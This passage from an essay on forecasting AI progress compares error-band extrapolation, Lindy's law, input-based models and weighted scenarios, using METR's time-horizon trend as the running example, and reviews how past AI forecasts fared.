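where K is the standard deviation of yearly growth. The term τ comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which the forecast repeats every year. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back. For an AI measure with three years of data, the uncertain growth rate is therefore the bigger problem in any forecast beyond three years.

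In real cost data, one good year often leads into another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter θ, the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next year's growth. The expected squared error becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m - 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) - 2θ]

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the past costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. At each date they used only the latest six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. With θ = 0, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones, but with θ = 0.63 the two matched well at almost every range. They chose 0.63 to get this match, but fitting a single number to thousands of errors leaves little room for overfitting. More than 11 years ahead, where they had less data, costs fell slightly more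 slowly than forecast.

Their worked example is solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They estimated from 33 yearly changes that the cost's growth rate was -0.10 per year and that K was 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(-1.7), or $0.15. With θ = 0.63, the typical error is 1.03, so the 95% interval runs from $0.02 to $1.13, and the chance that panels cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%. With θ = 0, the typical error would be 0.76 and that chance about 1%.

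The bands already allow for some changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model structural breaks, but their data contain several, and the errors that the formula matches include those caused by the breaks. They conclude that breaks are too small or too rare to make forecasting useless.

The test is less reassuring for AI. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The fastest in their data, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 per year, with a K of 0.83. METR's time horizon has recently grown at 1.96 per year, more than twice as fast as anything in the test.

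A single band also has the wrong shape for a chain of S-curves. In the nine-year example, the level nine years after an inflection point is about 6 if successors arrive on time and 1.1 if none do. A band centred on 6 can be wide enough to include 1.1, but it gives that outcome very little probability and gives more to the values in between, which neither case would produce.

### How long will a trend of a given age last?

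The second approach uses only the trend's age. Scott Alexander argues for it in the blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), a response to people who dismiss AI forecasts because every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually bends, but replies that this doesn't show when, and that forecasters too often assume the bend is happening as they write. For example, United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but the rates kept falling.

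For a process that the forecaster doesn't understand at all, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

The formula follows from a simple assumption. Suppose a trend is t years old and will last T years in total, and the forecaster has come across it at a random moment. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within x more years if T is less than t + x, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + x). The probability of this is

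1 - t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%, and the median remaining life is seven years. (The average remaining life is infinite under this formula, because it leaves some probability for extremely long trends.)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same rule in 1993. Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. Gott gave even odds that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

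The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that the usual derivation calculates the wrong probability. Among many trends observed at random moments, half are in the first half of their lives. But a forecaster who knows that a trend is seven years old needs to know what fraction of the trends that reach seven years also reach, say, nine, and this depends on how long such trends usually last. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) shows that the rule is right only if durations have no typical scale, so that the probability of a total duration T falls in proportion to 1/T².

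Dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its current age, and Gott would get odds of two to one. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so the bets looked very profitable for him, but he declined. None of the six lived long enough for Gott to have won.

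Nobody knows how long AI progress will last, but some of its time scales are known. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and spending on AI cannot grow faster than the world economy for long. Alexander accepts that a good model of the process beats Lindy's law, which is meant as a default for people who do not trust any such model. Anyone who expects progress to end earlier than the law suggests should be able to explain what they know that justifies this.

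Another objection is that a trend may become more fragile with age, as it uses up money and easy ideas. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, first considers a trend whose chance of ending is the same every year but unknown to the forecaster. Each year of survival is then evidence that the chance is low. If every constant rate was equally plausible at the start, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of exactly t/(t + x) of surviving x more, as in Lindy's law. Ord finds that the effect can arise even when the yearly chance of ending rises over time.

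Lindy's law also doesn't indicate how a trend will end. Alexander applies it to the time until a trend changes shape, which could mean a slowdown or an acceleration. METR's trend last changed shape around 2024, when it became steeper. The 22% is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a plateau, if the rule is right at all.

### Where does the trend begin?

Lindy's law needs a start date, and AI has several. The table applies the rule to five of them as of December 2026.

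| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | About 16.5 years | 11% |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 9.5 years | 17% |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | 20% |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4.0 years | 33% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 47% |

The last two dates begin new curves within a longer trend, so the rows do not have to contradict each other. Suppose the trend since GPT-2 ends only if the reasoning curve flattens and no successor takes over in time. Let s be the chance that a successor does. The two estimates agree if

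0.204 = 0.473 × (1 - s)

which gives s = 1 - 0.204/0.473 = 0.57. Someone who believes both the 20% and the 47% is therefore committed to a 57% chance that a successor arrives in time.

That figure depends on the length of the forecast. If a and b are the ages of the newer and the older trend, and x is the length of the forecast in years, then s = (b - a)/(b + x). This gives 63% for a one-year forecast and 44% for a five-year forecast. The chance of a timely successor could vary with the period, but nothing about research makes it follow this formula.

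The 57% is also only the value needed for consistency, so a forecaster should compare it with how often successors have arrived in the past. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to current models, including deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Three new paradigms in the 16.5 years since 2010 is an average of one every 5.5 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any two-year period is 1 - e^(-2/5.5), or about 30%. The long trend would then have a 0.473 × 0.70 = 33% chance of ending within two years, instead of 20%.

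This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The gaps between these landmarks shrank from seven years to five and then to two, and researchers probably look harder for a new method when the old one is fading. But a list compiled in hindsight includes only the methods that worked, and a new method may arrive without being strong enough to keep growth on trend.

### Modelling what drives the growth

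The third approach forecasts from the causes of the trend instead of extrapolating the trend itself. In the simplest version, the forecaster adds up the growth rates of the inputs and estimates how much capability has grown per unit of input growth. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about sixfold. In natural logs, these rates are 1.61 and 1.79, which add up to 3.40. METR's time horizon has grown at 1.96 on the same scale, so each unit of input growth has come with 0.58 units of horizon growth.

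If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips would still raise compute at about 0.40 per year. The horizon would then grow at 0.58 × (0.40 + 1.79) = 1.27 per year and double every 200 days instead of every 129. If efficiency gains also halved, because developers could run fewer experiments, the doubling time would rise to about 11 months. In this model, a budget freeze therefore leads to a slower exponential, unless several inputs stop growing at the same time.

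The weak point is the 0.58 figure, which comes from a period when reasoning models were new. If that approach is nearing its ceiling, the same inputs will produce smaller gains in capability. Modeling the inputs therefore helps with limits on money, chips and electricity, but it is still uncertain where the S-curve will flatten the conversion from inputs to capability.

Some inputs may also depend on the output. If AI does more of the research, better AI speeds up the search for even better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation for this feedback,

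speed of improvement = k × A^r

where A is the AI's capability or efficiency. Growth is exponential if r is 1, slower if r is lower, and faster if r is higher. Suppose efficiency is now growing at 1.79 per year. Two years later it would have risen 15-fold with r = 0.8, 36-fold with r = 1 and 540-fold with r = 1.2. Small disagreements about r, which nobody has measured well, thus lead to completely different forecasts.

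When r is above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve in practice than in the equation, because each round of feedback takes time. If a new generation of AI takes at least six months to develop and train, at most four rounds fit into two years. The curve can still rise faster than an exponential, but it cannot become vertical unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expects that some limit would eventually make even explosive growth level off, possibly many orders of magnitude above the start.

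### Four scenarios with explicit weights

The fourth approach gives each possible curve a probability and combines the results. The example here estimates the chance that METR's 80% time horizon, which was 3.1 hours in April 2026, exceeds a working month (167 hours) by December 2028. It assumes that the horizon is 6 hours in December 2026 and doubles every 129 days, like the 50% horizon.

Each scenario needs its own error band, but for simplicity all four use the same one. With three years of data, a forecast two years ahead and a K of 0.45, Farmer and Lafond's simpler formula gives a typical error of about 0.8, or a factor of 2.2. That K is an assumption, slightly higher than METR's interval for the doubling time implies.

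The two slowdown scenarios together get a weight of 35%, close to the 33% calculated above. The split between them and the 20% weight on acceleration are based on judgement.

| Scenario | Course until December 2028 | Weight | Median horizon | Chance of exceeding a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Doubling every 129 days | 45% | 304 hours | 77% |
| Plateau | Growth stops after one year | 20% | 43 hours | 4% |
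| Plateau, then new curve | Growth stops after one year and resumes six months later | 15% | 114 hours | 32% |
| Acceleration | Growth rate 1.5 times as high | 20% | 2,160 hours | Nearly 100% |

The combined probability is the sum of each weight times its chance:

0.45 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.60

A forecaster who used only the continuation scenario would have said 77%. The median of the mixture, about 245 hours, is not far below the 304 hours from simple extrapolation, but the spread is much wider. The middle 80% of the mixture runs from 37 to about 2,200 hours, compared with 109 to 850 for extrapolation alone.

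Adding ten percentage points to the plateau scenario's weight, and taking them from the other scenarios in proportion, lowers the chance of exceeding a working month by seven points. The same test raises the chance by five points for acceleration and changes it by about three for each of the other two scenarios. The plateau weight therefore matters most, and it depends largely on the start date. The chance of exceeding a working month is 70% if the slowdown scenarios together get 20%, as the trend since GPT-2 suggests, and 52% if they get 47%, as the reasoning curve suggests.

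Which scenario's weight matters most can depend on the question. The chance that the horizon exceeds a working year of 2,000 hours is 11%, and almost all of that comes from the acceleration scenario. Doubling the weight of acceleration would nearly double this chance, while moving weight between continuation and plateau would hardly change it.

### How have AI forecasters done?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. The table gives some of the forecasts.

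| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
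| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd expected frontier AI revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Todd's explanation for the misses is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or progress would return to its old pace, and Todd often chose a number halfway between. Over 18 months, a doubling time of 210 days gives a sixfold rise and one of 129 days gives a 19-fold rise. The halfway forecast, an 11-fold rise, is wrong by a factor of almost two whichever trend continues. A mixture would have given each outcome its own probability.

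Todd also read benchmark scores too literally at first, without allowing for the S-shaped path that they follow when ability rises steadily.

Other forecasting records are less one-sided. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

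In a period of fast growth, forecasters who expected fast growth will have a good record whether or not their reasoning was sound. Many of the misses in Todd's comparison also have the same cause, the steeper trend after 2024, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters always predict too little. Someone who had learned from years of low solar forecasts to expect more every year would have been wrong in 2026.

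Such a record is almost no evidence of how well anyone judges the risk of a plateau. Suppose one forecaster gave a plateau a 5% chance over those 18 months and another gave it 25%. No plateau came, so the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by only 0.95/0.75, or 1.27. Someone who trusted the two equally before should now give the first a 56% chance of having the better estimate. Yet choosing 5% rather than 25% would change the worked forecast more than most of its other assumptions.

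### Which observations should move the weights?

Evidence should change a scenario's weight in proportion to how much more likely that evidence is in that scenario than in another. The capability trend is weak evidence at first, because the scenarios in the example diverge strongly only after a year. Three other kinds of evidence can arrive sooner.

The growth rates of the components show which of them are sustaining the total's growth. If spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency all keep growing at their usual pace, the trend is more likely to continue. If one of them increasingly makes up for slower growth in the others and has a known limit, the forecast should give more weight to a plateau, even while the total stays on trend.

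The gain from the newest method per unit of effort is a more specific indicator. For reasoning models, this could be the rise in a broad capability index for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A decline in this gain suggests that the method is maturing. The overall trend can still continue, as it did in chips while the research effort needed for each gain rose for decades, but the decline matters a great deal once developers cannot keep multiplying the effort.

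The main indicator of acceleration is Ord's generation time, the gap between successive generations. If it shrinks while the gain per generation does not fall, forecasters should give acceleration more weight. Releases that come twice as often but bring half the gain each leave the growth rate unchanged.

Suppose that in 2027 the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is half what it was a year earlier. A forecaster might judge the chance of seeing this to be 20% under continuation, 60% under either slowdown scenario and 10% under acceleration. Multiplying the old weights by these chances and rescaling to total 100% gives new weights of 28% for continuation, 38% for a plateau, 28% for a plateau followed by a new curve, and 6% for acceleration. The chance of exceeding a working month by December 2028 falls from 60% to 39%.

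Signs of a successor would raise this forecast less. Moving ten points of probability from the plateau scenario to the new-curve scenario adds less than three points to the forecast, because a method that takes over in mid-2028 has only six months to lift the horizon. The same shift could matter far more in a forecast to 2032.
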